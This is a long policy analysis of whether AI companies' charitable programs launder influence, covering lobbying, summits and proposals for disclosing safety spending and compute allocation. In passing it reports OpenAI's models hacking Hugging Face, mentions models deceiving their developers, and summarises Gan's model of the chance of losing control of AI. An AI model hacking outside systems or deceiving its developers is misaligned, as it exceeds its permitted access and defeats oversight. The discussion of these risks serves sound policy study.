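### Gifts that follow committee seats

The best evidence that companies use charity politically comes from *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), which compared grants from 324 foundations of large American companies with seats in Congress from 1998 to 2014. For each company and House district, the study counted how many of the company's main lobbying issues came before a committee on which the district's representative sat. In 2010, for example, the Walmart Foundation gave $6,000 to the Joe Baca Foundation in California.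 Baca, the local congressman, sat on the Financial Services Committee, and Walmart was fighting Visa and Mastercard over card fees.

A bank may give generously in New York simply because its staff live there. To rule that out, Bertrand and colleagues tracked how a foundation's grants to a district changed as the district's representative joined or left committees. They also tracked donations from the company's political action committee (PAC), the fund it uses to support candidates. When the number of shared issues rose by 10%, PAC donations rose by about 6.4% and foundation grants by about 0.4%. Grants to a district also fell when its representative left Congress and later recovered, much as PAC donations did.

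Bertrand and colleagues used these two responses to estimate how much corporate charity is political. If all PAC money is political and all charity were too, both should respond equally to committee seats. Charity responded 6.3% as strongly (0.040 divided by 0.637), so they inferred that about 6.3% of it is politically motivated. Statistical uncertainty in the charity figure alone gives a range of about 2% to 11%. The method also assumes that a committee seat raises the value of grants and PAC donations to the company by the same proportion. If it raises the value of PAC donations twice as much, the political share of charity doubles to 12.6%.

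The study measured only grants from corporate foundations, which made up about $5.5 billion of the $18 billion that American companies gave in 2014. 6.3% of those grants is about $350 million, or 11% of that year's federal lobbying spending. If the same share applied to all corporate giving, the total would be $1.13 billion, or 35% of lobbying spending. Direct gifts could be more or less political than foundation grants, and outsiders can't easily check because companies don't have to name the recipients.

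The link between giving and committee seats was strongest for education and human services. For health and the environment, it was too weak to distinguish from chance. This evidence suggests that Alzheimer's grants are unlikely to be a tool of influence, while Microsoft's training programs and the OpenAI Foundation's community grants are closer to the kind of giving that followed committee seats. Bertrand and colleagues did not measure whether representatives did anything in return.

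### Recipients who comment alongside their donors

A later study, *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), looked more directly at policy by testing whether nonprofits that comment on proposed federal rules are as independent as they seem. When an American federal agency proposes a rule, it publishes a draft, usually takes public comments for 30 to 60 days, and discusses them when it publishes the final version. Comments from nonprofits can carry extra weight because nonprofits seem to have no money at stake. The study collected about 16,000 comments by large companies and 52,000 by nonprofits that had received corporate grants, all from 2003 to 2016.

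A company and a nonprofit were 76% more likely to comment on the same rule if the company had donated to the nonprofit that year or the year before. The comparison was with the same pair in other years, so the increase doesn't just reflect lasting shared interests, such as those between drug companies and health charities. The absolute increase was small. An average pair commented on the same rule in 0.175% of years, and a recent gift added 0.133 percentage points, or about one extra case in 750. But companies give to many nonprofits, and about a tenth of the average company's comments were on rules that a nonprofit it had recently funded also commented on.

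After a gift, the wording of a recipient's comments also moved slightly closer to the donor's, by about 6% of a standard deviation, though the result was of borderline statistical significance. Bertrand and colleagues measured this by comparing the words in the comments, giving more weight to unusual ones. Because recipients could use similar words to oppose their donors, they also compared tone. They found no sign of such opposition, but also no sign that gifts brought the two sides' tone closer together.

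The effect on regulators was larger. When a recent recipient commented on the same rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was 16% of a standard deviation closer to the company's comment. Agencies that usually name commenters cited the company 33% more often. Adjusting for the company's lobbying of the agency hardly changed these results. The results cover only the agency's discussion, because the legal text of a rule is too unlike a comment to compare, so a company may have won the regulator's attention without changing the rule.

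Some nonprofits may have changed their views for corporate money. After a $1 million gift from the Coca-Cola Foundation, the American Association of Pediatric Dentistry went from calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay to calling the evidence "unclear". A more innocent explanation is that companies fund nonprofits that already agree with them, which helps those nonprofits speak. Bertrand and colleagues point out that even this can mislead regulators, who will overestimate how widely outsiders support the company if they don't know about the gift.

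Attention laundering depends partly on critics staying silent, which is harder to detect. A charity that drops a planned complaint about AI risk leaves no comment to analyze, and the sample excludes nonprofits that never commented on any rule. In the closest AI case, OpenAI promised grants during its restructuring, but they did not quiet its organized critics. The OpenAI Foundation files charity tax forms, so researchers could eventually compare its grants with committee seats and comments. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund won't be a registered charity, so it probably won't have to file the forms that made both studies possible.

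### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments have also discussed AI at four international summits, and the emphasis moved from danger to benefit.

| Summit | Emphasis | Notable announcements involving companies |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Severe risks from advanced models | Published safety policies, and government tests before release |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Promise by 16 companies to set limits for severe risks |
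| Paris, February 2025 | Public-interest AI, jobs and investment | Current AI, a public-interest fund that began with $400 million |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Benefits, especially for poorer countries | Promises to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages |

Benefits were on the agenda of the international AI summits from the start. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed, opens with AI's opportunities before discussing possible catastrophic harm. Companies made their strongest promise on risk six months later in Seoul, where innovation and inclusion were more prominent. The signers agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. So discussion of benefits did not prevent a commitment on risk in 2024.

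The Seoul signers also agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, which is why Meta and Microsoft both released theirs in February 2025. Companies were therefore keeping a promise about risk even though the Paris summit was mostly about other topics. But neither Paris nor New Delhi produced a new promise as strong as Seoul's. The New Delhi promise to test models in more languages is modest safety work, but it doesn't limit what a company may build.

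Government priorities explain this shift better than corporate charity does. The host country largely sets a summit's agenda, and India had good reason to care about access to AI. The American position had also changed. Vice President JD Vance said in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Companies did supply material for the new theme. Microsoft's Smith and Crampton, for example, timed their account of the company's spending in poorer countries to coincide with the New Delhi summit. There is no sign that this or any other corporate program persuaded a government to drop risk from the agenda.

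The New Delhi summit's emphasis on benefits may have made governments less likely to ask companies why they were loosening their safety promises. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally in the same month as the summit. A meeting about severe risk would have been an obvious place to raise the issue, though nobody can know whether that would have changed anything.

### Whether "AI for good" hides faults or finds them

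Shortly before the New Delhi summit, the AI researcher Abeba Birhane argued in an interview, *AI for Good* (2026), that talk of benefits was itself a problem. She says that hunger and violence against women are political problems that no tool can solve, and that models trained on biased data will repeat the bias even when the people using them mean well. She also accuses Microsoft and Google of promoting good causes while their technology supports war and worsens inequality. She thinks the "AI for good" label lets companies tell the public that "you can't criticize us".

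Birhane's most useful point for policymakers is, in effect, that governments demand proof of harm before they restrict AI but adopt it on the basis of "potentials and promises". She says the summits had spent very little time on whether good evidence for the benefits existed. Such evidence would be hard to find in many company reports. Anthropic can show that Claude speeds up Ebola reports, but faster reports don't necessarily mean fewer deaths. A regulator who weighs an exaggerated benefit against a realistic risk will tend to make the rules too loose.

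The interview includes no case in which a government did this because of a company's charitable program, so it describes how laundering might work but doesn't show that it happened. Birhane does not reject all socially useful technology, but she would drop the phrase "AI for good" and give the money to small community projects, which rarely use the label. Many of the OpenAI Foundation's grants go to small groups, and recipients need not use AI, so her criticism applies better to large partnerships built around a company's own products.

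Joshi (2024), in *‘AI for Good’ Partnerships Can Make AI Better*, starts from similar complaints but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Joshi describes an AI model for estimating cattle weight that classed healthy Kenyan cows as undernourished because it had been trained on larger Western breeds. Herders lost trust in AI tools as a result. A developer that hears about such a fault can fix it for later users.

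Joshi wants developers to give charities technical guidance, help them assess risks, and agree with them on how much risk is acceptable in a fragile setting. Charities would then keep testing the models, including by trying to make them fail, and report back through a formal channel. On these terms, a beneficial-AI program would complement safety spending, because the developer would have to pay people to support the tests and act on the results. Joshi doesn't claim that most partnerships work this way. Companies often hand over free credits and count the possible uses, without taking responsibility for what goes wrong.

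Birhane and Joshi differ mainly over whether the faults can be fixed from inside such a partnership. Better data can correct a model that misjudges cows, but it can't make a government distribute food more fairly. Microsoft's work with Indian communities on testing supports Joshi on the narrower point that partnerships can fix a model's faults. Neither argument has much bearing on the gravest risks, such as a model deceiving its developers, which is unlikely to be discovered in a clinic or on a farm.

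### The charge that extreme risk distracts from present harm

Other critics reverse the laundering charge, saying that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harm AI already does. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) quotes Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, as saying the companies were "deprioritizing" risks that exist today. Her example was military AI, which already helps to kill people. She thinks Silicon Valley is more comfortable discussing unproven threats than surveillance or the environmental harm from data centers.

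Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* replies to an older version of the charge, which the researchers Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Deborah Raji had made against AI safety groups. The essay is not neutral, since its writer identifies as a member of the safety community. It argues that industry lobbying outweighs both camps, and that both camps supported the European Union's AI Act and the Biden administration's executive order on AI. It also notes that Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, urged people to set aside "speculative future risks" and concentrate on current problems. This example suggests that companies don't always prefer to discuss extreme risk, and that they can use either subject to avoid the other.

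In late July 2026, just after OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, the Senate Commerce Committee postponed work on a broad AI bill until after its August recess but kept the Kids Online Safety Act and the CHATBOT Act on the next week's agenda, Transformer reported. This is limited evidence that alarm about extreme risk did not crowd out concern for children's safety, at least in that committee. Shoker's point about military AI could still be right, because child safety has far more supporters in Congress.

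### Lobbying and election money

Companies that want to change a law can do so more directly through lobbying than through charity. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

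Election spending is much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the November midterms. AI safety groups and individual donors who support regulation had spent $48 million by mid-October, according to Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026).

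| Channel | Amount | Period | Source of the money |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Federal lobbying | $7.5 million | July–September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia |
| Federal lobbying | $5.9 million | July–September 2026 | Meta |
| Gifts to industry-affiliated political groups | Over $180 million | Before the 2026 midterms | AI companies, executives and investors |
| Election spending for regulation | $48 million | 2026 election cycle, to mid-October | Safety groups and individual donors |
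| Community grants | $50 million | October 2026 | OpenAI Foundation |
| All grants approved | $1 billion | Eight months to early December 2026 | OpenAI Foundation |

The $180 million election figure is money given to political groups, which had not yet spent all of it, while the $48 million figure is money spent. Leading the Future, a group backed by technology executives and investors, still had more than $31 million at the end of June. The larger figure also includes gifts from Anthropic, which has called for regulation for years. The two figures therefore don't show that opponents of regulation outspent supporters by almost four to one. Curi reports that the groups favouring faster AI development spent less than their opponents had expected.

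Beneficial-AI programs have far larger budgets than lobbying. The OpenAI Foundation's approvals averaged about $375 million a quarter, 50 times what the three companies spent on federal lobbying in the third quarter. Even a small political share could matter. If 6.3% of the $50 million in community grants were political, as in the study of committee seats, that would be about $3.2 million. OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a *Financial Times* report. But the 6.3% is an average for other companies in other decades, and there is no evidence that it applies to the Foundation.

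Lobbying is also likely to influence a bill more per dollar than charity, because a lobbyist can ask for a particular clause. For example, Punchbowl News, cited by Transformer, attributed the July delay of the Senate's broad AI bill to opposition from Anthropic and Senator Maria Cantwell, mainly to a provision that would have let companies report their models' risks without publishing the reports. Anthropic wanted a stricter rule than the draft contained, and could ask for one without a health program.

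Charity and lobbying may still reinforce each other. Bertrand and colleagues cite research by Richter, who found that companies with very good or very bad social ratings lobby more than those in between, and that investors value the combination of good ratings and heavy lobbying. But employees provided the clearest recent check on a company leader's political spending. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, planned a second donation to Leading the Future of $25 million, half the size of the Foundation's October community grants, but withdrew it partly because employees revolted.

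### The warnings of 2026

In 2026, corporate beneficial-AI programs grew faster than ever, and so did demands over AI risk. If the programs were effectively diverting attention from risk, companies with growing programs should have faced weaker demands. Some of the demands came from the companies' own staff. In July, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI could soon advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

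An early version had 1,171 signers, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more than 1,200 a day after publication. The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of public benefit; and Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants. At least some of the people in charge of beneficial-AI programs were therefore asking for more attention to risk, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their programs exist to reduce that attention.

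Representative Josh Gottheimer endorsed the statement and called for mandatory rules, according to his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to slow down together, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). President Trump instead called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" meant to help China, a stated reason unrelated to the companies' charity.

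This is good evidence against the claim that beneficial programs stopped debate about risk, but weaker evidence against the claim that they reduced it. OpenAI's models had just hacked another company, which could have outweighed any goodwill the programs had earned. Demands might have been stronger without the programs.

Skeptics also doubt that the warnings prove much about the companies' motives. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight, just as they prepared to sell shares to the public. Rules can also protect large companies from small ones. A hypothetical testing requirement that cost every developer $10 million would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, but 10% of the revenue of a rival that brought in $100 million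 that quarter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the problem in July, saying he wanted to pace development in a way that "does not feel like regulatory capture for anyone".

The July statement was also easy to support because it asked for tools to slow development later, not a slowdown now. The writer Garrison Lovely, quoted in Transformer, thought its main appeal was "how unobjectionable it was". OpenAI's two-week training pause that August is better evidence of sincerity because it interrupted the company's own work. Anthropic's objection to unpublished risk reports is also better evidence, although a company that already publishes such reports loses little if its rivals must do the same. OpenAI endorsed the employees' statement, but that same week it joined Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies in urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions"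 on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic did not sign that letter.

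## Proposals to report safety spending separately

The Senate dispute of July 2026 was about whether to require AI companies to publish what they learn about their models' risks. Several proposals from the same year would also require companies to disclose or guarantee the resources they devote to reducing those risks. Most of these proposals come from people who want to slow AI development and have little interest in corporate charity, but the figures requested would help show whether beneficial-AI programs take resources from safety work.

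### What companies must report now

American accounting rules let a company report research and development as a single total. From the 2027 financial year, public companies will have to split large expense lines, such as research, into components that include employee pay and depreciation. These components group costs by what the company bought, so the accounts could show how much it paid its researchers but not how many of them worked on safety.

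California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers with revenue above $500 million a year to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk. The framework must cover subjects such as danger thresholds, safeguards and security, but it doesn't have to include budgets. Companies haven't volunteered budgets in these documents either. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 companies and finds nine common elements, such as conditions for halting development, none of which is an amount of money, staff or compute.

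The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to give the people who manage severe risks appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. The code lets each company's management decide what is appropriate, sets no minimum, and doesn't require anyone to publish the amounts. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign.

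The nearest American precedent is a pollution rule. Since the 1970s, the Securities and Exchange Commission has required publicly traded companies to disclose material capital spending on environmental controls, such as equipment that cleans a power plant's smoke. Regulators can therefore require companies to report spending on one purpose separately. But the same rule would work badly for AI safety, because it covers only capital spending, and safety work consists mostly of salaries and of computing that companies often rent. The rule also applies only to sums large enough to matter to investors, and a company could argue that a safety budget of 2% or 3% of its expenses was too small to report.

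### Dean and Larsen's plan for compute

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute and let an outsider check the figures. They call this verified compute allocation disclosure.

The company would start by logging every job that runs on its chips, including the chip type and hours used. For a research job, the log would also record the owner, code and data, and link to any AI agent that started the job and any further jobs it launched. For a misuse monitor, the log would link to the work that the monitor checks.

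The company would then convert all the hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, because newer chips do more computation per hour. Next, AI systems and employees would sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. Work that makes models both safer and more capable would count as capability work. The company would also estimate how much of its computing capacity sat idle.

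The company would then publish the percentages, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, its likely errors and short descriptions of about 30 projects from outside the capability category. It would choose these projects at random, weighted by the compute they used. Dean and Larsen propose putting the disclosures first in the frameworks that SB 53 already requires, then moving them to a channel with real liability, such as financial reports. SB 53's largest penalty is $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI expected to spend on compute every ten minutes in 2026.

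In the last step, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the plan with invented figures for a company before and after it moves compute away from capability research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that the company also trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, without training on the traffic | 19% | 51% |
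| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

(The 1% is the difference between the 20% they give for all capability uses and the 19% for capability research.)

The change frees 46 percentage points of compute. Of these, 32 (about 70%) go to serving customers, seven to other research and seven to safeguards, so safety gets at most 30%. Each use grows to about 2.7 times its earlier size, so safety gets no priority over customers. This makes sense for Dean and Larsen's purpose, because chips used to serve customers are not training a more dangerous model. They roughly estimate that holding capability work to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI.

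The published percentages would not separate safety from beneficial-AI programs. "Other research" means research that does little to advance capabilities, so it could include a model for designing proteins. Free access for a hospital would count as serving customers. A company could therefore raise its share of other research from 4% to 11% entirely through charitable science.

The descriptions of randomly chosen projects would help expose this. If a quarter of the compute for other research went to protein design, the chance that none of the 30 descriptions mentioned it would be about 1 in 5,600 (0.75 to the 30th power). If the share were only 5%, protein design would be absent from a single report about a fifth of the time, but it would almost certainly appear in at least one report over a year. These odds assume that the company describes its projects honestly.

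Dean and Larsen worry about executives who lie, staff who hide projects from their own leaders, research that runs on computers outside the log, and capability work recorded under another name. They consider the basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the method with these measures would be accurate enough to check a fall in capability research from 64% to 19%. It would be less useful for safety research, because the error would be larger than the entire 4% share for other research in the first column.

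### What counts as capability work

All these figures depend on what counts as capability work. Westover and Sheffield point out that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. Nobody could get around a limit based on that definition, but the limit would also restrict safety research and public access to models. They therefore exempt narrow safety work and narrow product development. They count doubtful cases as capability work, since they think it worse to miss capability research than to include something harmless. They also treat work that uses very little compute as negligible.

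Three cases show what these rules would do in practice.

Training on human feedback makes a model both safer and more useful. It is at best a doubtful case of safety spending, so a large run would count as capability work.

Spending on AI agents that do safety research is harder to classify. If a company uses existing agents to look for signs of deception in a model, the work could qualify as narrow safety. If it trains the agents to be better researchers, the training should count as capability work, because the same agents could help build the next model. A project that does both would then report spending in both categories.

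A specialized model for designing vaccines would probably count as narrow product development, since skill with proteins does little to improve AI research. If the company instead added the same biology data to its main model's training data, that training run would count as capability work, even though both models might serve the same charitable program.

Counting doubtful cases as capability work makes sense for a limit on capability research, because companies would want to disguise such research as something else. The same rule makes the reported safety figure a minimum. Disclosing only compute can also leave out useful safety work. Twenty researchers who study small models might use almost no compute, so their work would barely show up even if their salaries came to $10 million a year.

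### How large a minimum

Some proposals would set a minimum for safety spending as well as measure it. Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that the government require 25% of compute to go to safety and 70% to outside customers. A November LessWrong post by ptd (2026), *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, would require 25% only once models reached a set level of ability.

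The proposals use different denominators, so the table converts all but one of them using Gan's reference case, in which all research takes 55% of compute. The exception is the proposal from Lifland and colleagues, which limits research itself. The conversion also assumes that a third of a research budget buys a third of research compute.

| Proposal | Minimum for safety | Share of all compute | Share of research compute |
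|---|---|---:|---:|
| Bengio and co-authors | A third of AI research budgets | 18% | 33% |
| ptd | 25% of compute, from a set level of ability | 25% | 45% |
| Lifland and colleagues | 25% of compute, with 70% for customers | 25% | 83% |

The two 25% minimums would leave very different amounts of compute for capability research. Under Lifland and colleagues' version, customers and safety together take 95% of compute, leaving 5% for capability research and everything else. Under ptd's version, a company that kept 45% for customers could spend 30% on capability research. The one-third minimum is the lowest of the three as a share of all compute. It is also easier to meet than it appears, because "ethical use" could include some beneficial-AI programs, so a company might meet part of its safety minimum by funding an education project.

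ptd's trigger is a score of 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI ability into one scale. The record stood at 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. ptd arrives at the number by comparing AI with nuclear power. The worst nuclear disaster caused about $700 billion in damage, while the 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which ptd calls arguably the most damaging AI attack, cost $3 billion to $6 billion when the best public model scored 169. ptd assumes that every five points double the danger. A rise of 36 points, from 169 to 205, would then multiply the damage by about 150, to between $440 billion and $880 billion.

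This calculation is very rough, as ptd admits, and depends heavily on treating one theft as a measure of AI's danger. The 25% figure also comes from nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for at least 20% to 30% of capital costs. But a plant's safety equipment, such as emergency cooling, is more like operational safeguards than research. A company following the analogy could reasonably count its misuse filters towards the 25%, so safety research might gain very little.

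The trigger might also come too late. ptd cites a forecast that AI will outperform top human experts at about 210 on the index, only five points above the trigger, and calls the proposal "obviously, not enough". The argument for the proposal is that companies might agree to it, which would set a precedent for stricter rules. Because the trigger relies on a public score, a company could also pass 205 without setting it off by keeping the model for its own use.

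Lifland and colleagues would have auditors check that companies publish the code and results of all work counted toward the 25% of compute, with limited exceptions, rather than decide what counts as safety research. A company that used this compute for capability research would be giving its discoveries to competitors, which should discourage cheating. The main drawback is that some safety research is risky to publish, such as a study of how to get past a model's safeguards, and every exception for such work makes cheating easier.

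### Wider use as an alternative to safety

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes that policymakers decide which kinds of automated AI research would be dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would encourage it to move resources either to wider use of AI, including new applications like AlphaFold, or to research that makes further automation safer by improving the models or society's defences. The proposal would not require that any compute go to safety.

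A company could satisfy this proposal with a large beneficial-AI program and no new safety research, because the rule deliberately treats the two as substitutes. Risk could still fall even if the safety budget stayed the same, because the resources would come out of dangerous capability research. IFP also argues that putting resources into applications might spread AI's benefits more widely than an all-out effort to automate research.

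Wider use earns money and safety research often doesn't, so a company free to choose under IFP's scheme would probably put most of the resources into products, and might describe some of them as charitable. Wider use can also create a need for new safeguards, as a powerful biology tool does. Requiring a small minimum for safety would address both problems and still let companies choose where the rest goes.

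### Whether customers or capability research should pay

A minimum for safety compute doesn't by itself determine which other uses get less. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a regulator who divides one company's compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The regulator wants to minimize the chance that people permanently lose control of AI during a period of very rapid progress. This period starts when AI can automate coding and lasts 18 months at full speed.

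The first of the model's three main parts is the speed of progress, which rises with the square root of the compute used for capability research. Halving that compute therefore slows progress by about 29%, and the company finishes in 22.1 months because its total compute keeps growing.

Safety knowledge also grows, at a rate that depends on safety's share of compute. In the reference case, where that share is 5%, half of the learning comes from sources that need no dedicated compute, such as studying models in use. The other half rises with the square root of the share. At a share s, the rate of learning is 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s ÷ 5%) times the reference rate, so doubling the share from 5% to 10% raises the rate by only about a fifth.

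The third part is danger, which rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. Each month of having a powerful model adds danger, and so does each step towards a stronger one. Gan adds up the danger over the period to get H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75% corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

Gan limits customers' loss to 11.5% of the value they would otherwise get during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Within that limit, safety can receive a constant 14.8% of compute instead of 5%, if the increase comes from compute that would otherwise serve customers. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 58%.

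Spending the safety compute early, with more than a third of compute going to safety at the start and 5% by the halfway point in capability, lowers the chance further, to 51%. What the company learns early protects it from then on, and customers lose less at that stage because models are weaker and compute is scarcer. A promise of safety compute without a schedule, like OpenAI's in 2023, could therefore be worth much less than its headline share suggests.

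Taking compute from capability research also slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. At the 14.8% share, one more unit from this source reduces danger 25% more than a unit from customers. But it also delays the finished AI and any benefit to customers. The better source depends on how much compute can serve customers once capability research is complete. If they could use more than 63.5% of it, safety work should take compute from customers now, because they would lose a lot from a delay. If they could use less, it should take compute from capability research as well.

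The answer also depends on how much of its compute the company already uses for capability research. If the share is above 64%, cutting capability research causes so little delay that it is the better place to cut in every case. Anthropic's prospectus implies that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and Anthropic's own use of its models as well as research. Capability research would be the better place to cut if it made up most of the 73%, but its share of total compute could be below 64%.

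The fall from 75% to 51% depends on assumed inputs, so it is not a forecast. The 75% comes from an AI Futures Project scenario, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match a judgment that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the danger to 40%. The proportional result is more reliable. The plan roughly halves H, which would reduce a 25% chance of catastrophe to 14%. The benefit would be smaller if safety research were much less productive than Gan assumes.

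Gan also tests what a regulator would most need to know before committing to fixed shares. In one set of tests, the worst plausible mistake adds 5.9 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. A regulator who knew whether safety work also advances capability would avoid that whole increase, but knowing whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. This is a good reason to give work that advances both safety and capability its own line in spending reports.

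### A one-page account

A useful account would cover money and staff as well as compute, and would list beneficial-AI programs separately from safety. The company and figures in the example below are invented.

| Line | This year ($ million) | Last year ($ million) | Full-time staff this year | Share of compute this year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safety research | 280 | 200 | 200 | 3% |
| Operational safeguards | 340 | 150 | 200 | 4% |
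| Research serving both safety and capability | 440 | 200 | 160 | 6% |
| Capability research | 4,400 | 1,950 | 1,600 | 60% |
| Serving customers | 1,700 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Beneficial-AI programs, cash and staff | 100 | 30 | 40 | 0% |
| Beneficial-AI programs, in kind, at cost | 60 | 20 | 0 | 1% |
| Grants for outside defences | 40 | 10 | 20 | 0% |
| Idle compute | 360 | 240 | 0 | 6% |
| Everything else | 280 | 200 | 560 | 0% |
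| Total | 8,000 | 4,000 | 3,780 | 100% |

Four notes would complete the page:

- **In-kind gifts:** The list price was $200 million.
- **Transfers:** Thirty people left safety research. Eighteen moved to capability research, seven to work that serves both ends, and five left the company. None moved to beneficial-AI programs.
- **Definitions:** The company changed none this year. If it changes one, it must recalculate last year's figures in the same way.
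- **Delays:** The company held back one model for three weeks for safety reasons.

In this example, safety research grew by 40% but fell from 5% to 3.5% of total spending. It would have needed another $120 million to keep its share. The rest of the page shows that capability research grew by $2.45 billion and that most of the people who left safety research moved there. This makes it much less likely that beneficial-AI programs, which grew by $110 million, displaced safety spending, as a reader might suspect from the safety and beneficial-AI totals alone.

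The page still can't prove why safety's share fell. The company might have hired more safety researchers without the health program, but no account records people it didn't hire. The note on transfers would, however, give outsiders evidence they lacked when OpenAI closed the Superalignment team. Some safety measures, such as the delays, also reduce revenue without appearing in any budget.

### Weaknesses of the account

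A company could improve its figures by relabelling existing work. Moving $100 million from the joint line to safety research would raise reported safety research spending to $380 million without changing anyone's work. Recalculating last year's figures on the same basis would expose most of this relabelling, because last year's total would rise too. Descriptions of randomly selected projects would help expose the rest. Staff counts should be in full-time equivalents, so that an engineer who spends a few hours a week on safety, like some of Microsoft's "champions", isn't counted as full-time safety staff.

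Work that serves two ends is harder to report because there is often no correct way to divide it. A company that teaches a model to report its own mistakes has made it both safer and more useful, and splitting the cost in half would be arbitrary. The joint line avoids the split and gives readers a range. In the example, safety research is 5.5% of all research spending without the joint work and 14% with it. Critics and companies could prefer different figures, but they would be arguing from the same facts. Companies could put too much work in the joint line, so auditors should check it most closely.

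Companies may object that publishing the account would help rivals. This is a reasonable concern to some extent for details such as which training method uses the most chips, but much less so for broad totals. A rival that learned that capability research takes 60% of compute would still not know how to copy that research. Anthropic has already published a weekly safety share and enough financial data for Gan to estimate how much compute is used to serve paying customers. Delaying publication by a few months would probably protect most plans that were still sensitive.

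The hardest objection to answer is that higher spending does not guarantee greater safety. A careful team with few chips might prevent more harm than a wasteful team with many, and a company that had to meet a minimum could run pointless experiments to reach it. Under Gan's square-root assumption, each extra unit of safety compute also produces less than the one before. Readers can learn little from a safety budget about whether executives will listen to a warning. The account would show where resources went, but readers would need incident reports and outside tests to judge the results, so nobody should use it to rank companies by safety.

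### What outside checkers can publish

An audit helps the public only if the auditor can publish what it finds. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data but kept the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR could state its main conclusions freely but could not publish most of its best evidence. Anthropic said it withheld that evidence to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

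METR had negotiated some protection against misleading cuts. It could reveal that Anthropic had removed material, and whether any finding depended heavily on that material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some of the cuts were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had little evidence for testing METR's interpretation against others.

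The missing evidence concerned METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated the pace at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

An accurate statement can also give readers the wrong impression. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The same could happen with spending, where "less than 10%"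 might mean 9.9% or 1%. Companies should therefore have to publish an estimate and a range, not just whether their spending is above or below a threshold.

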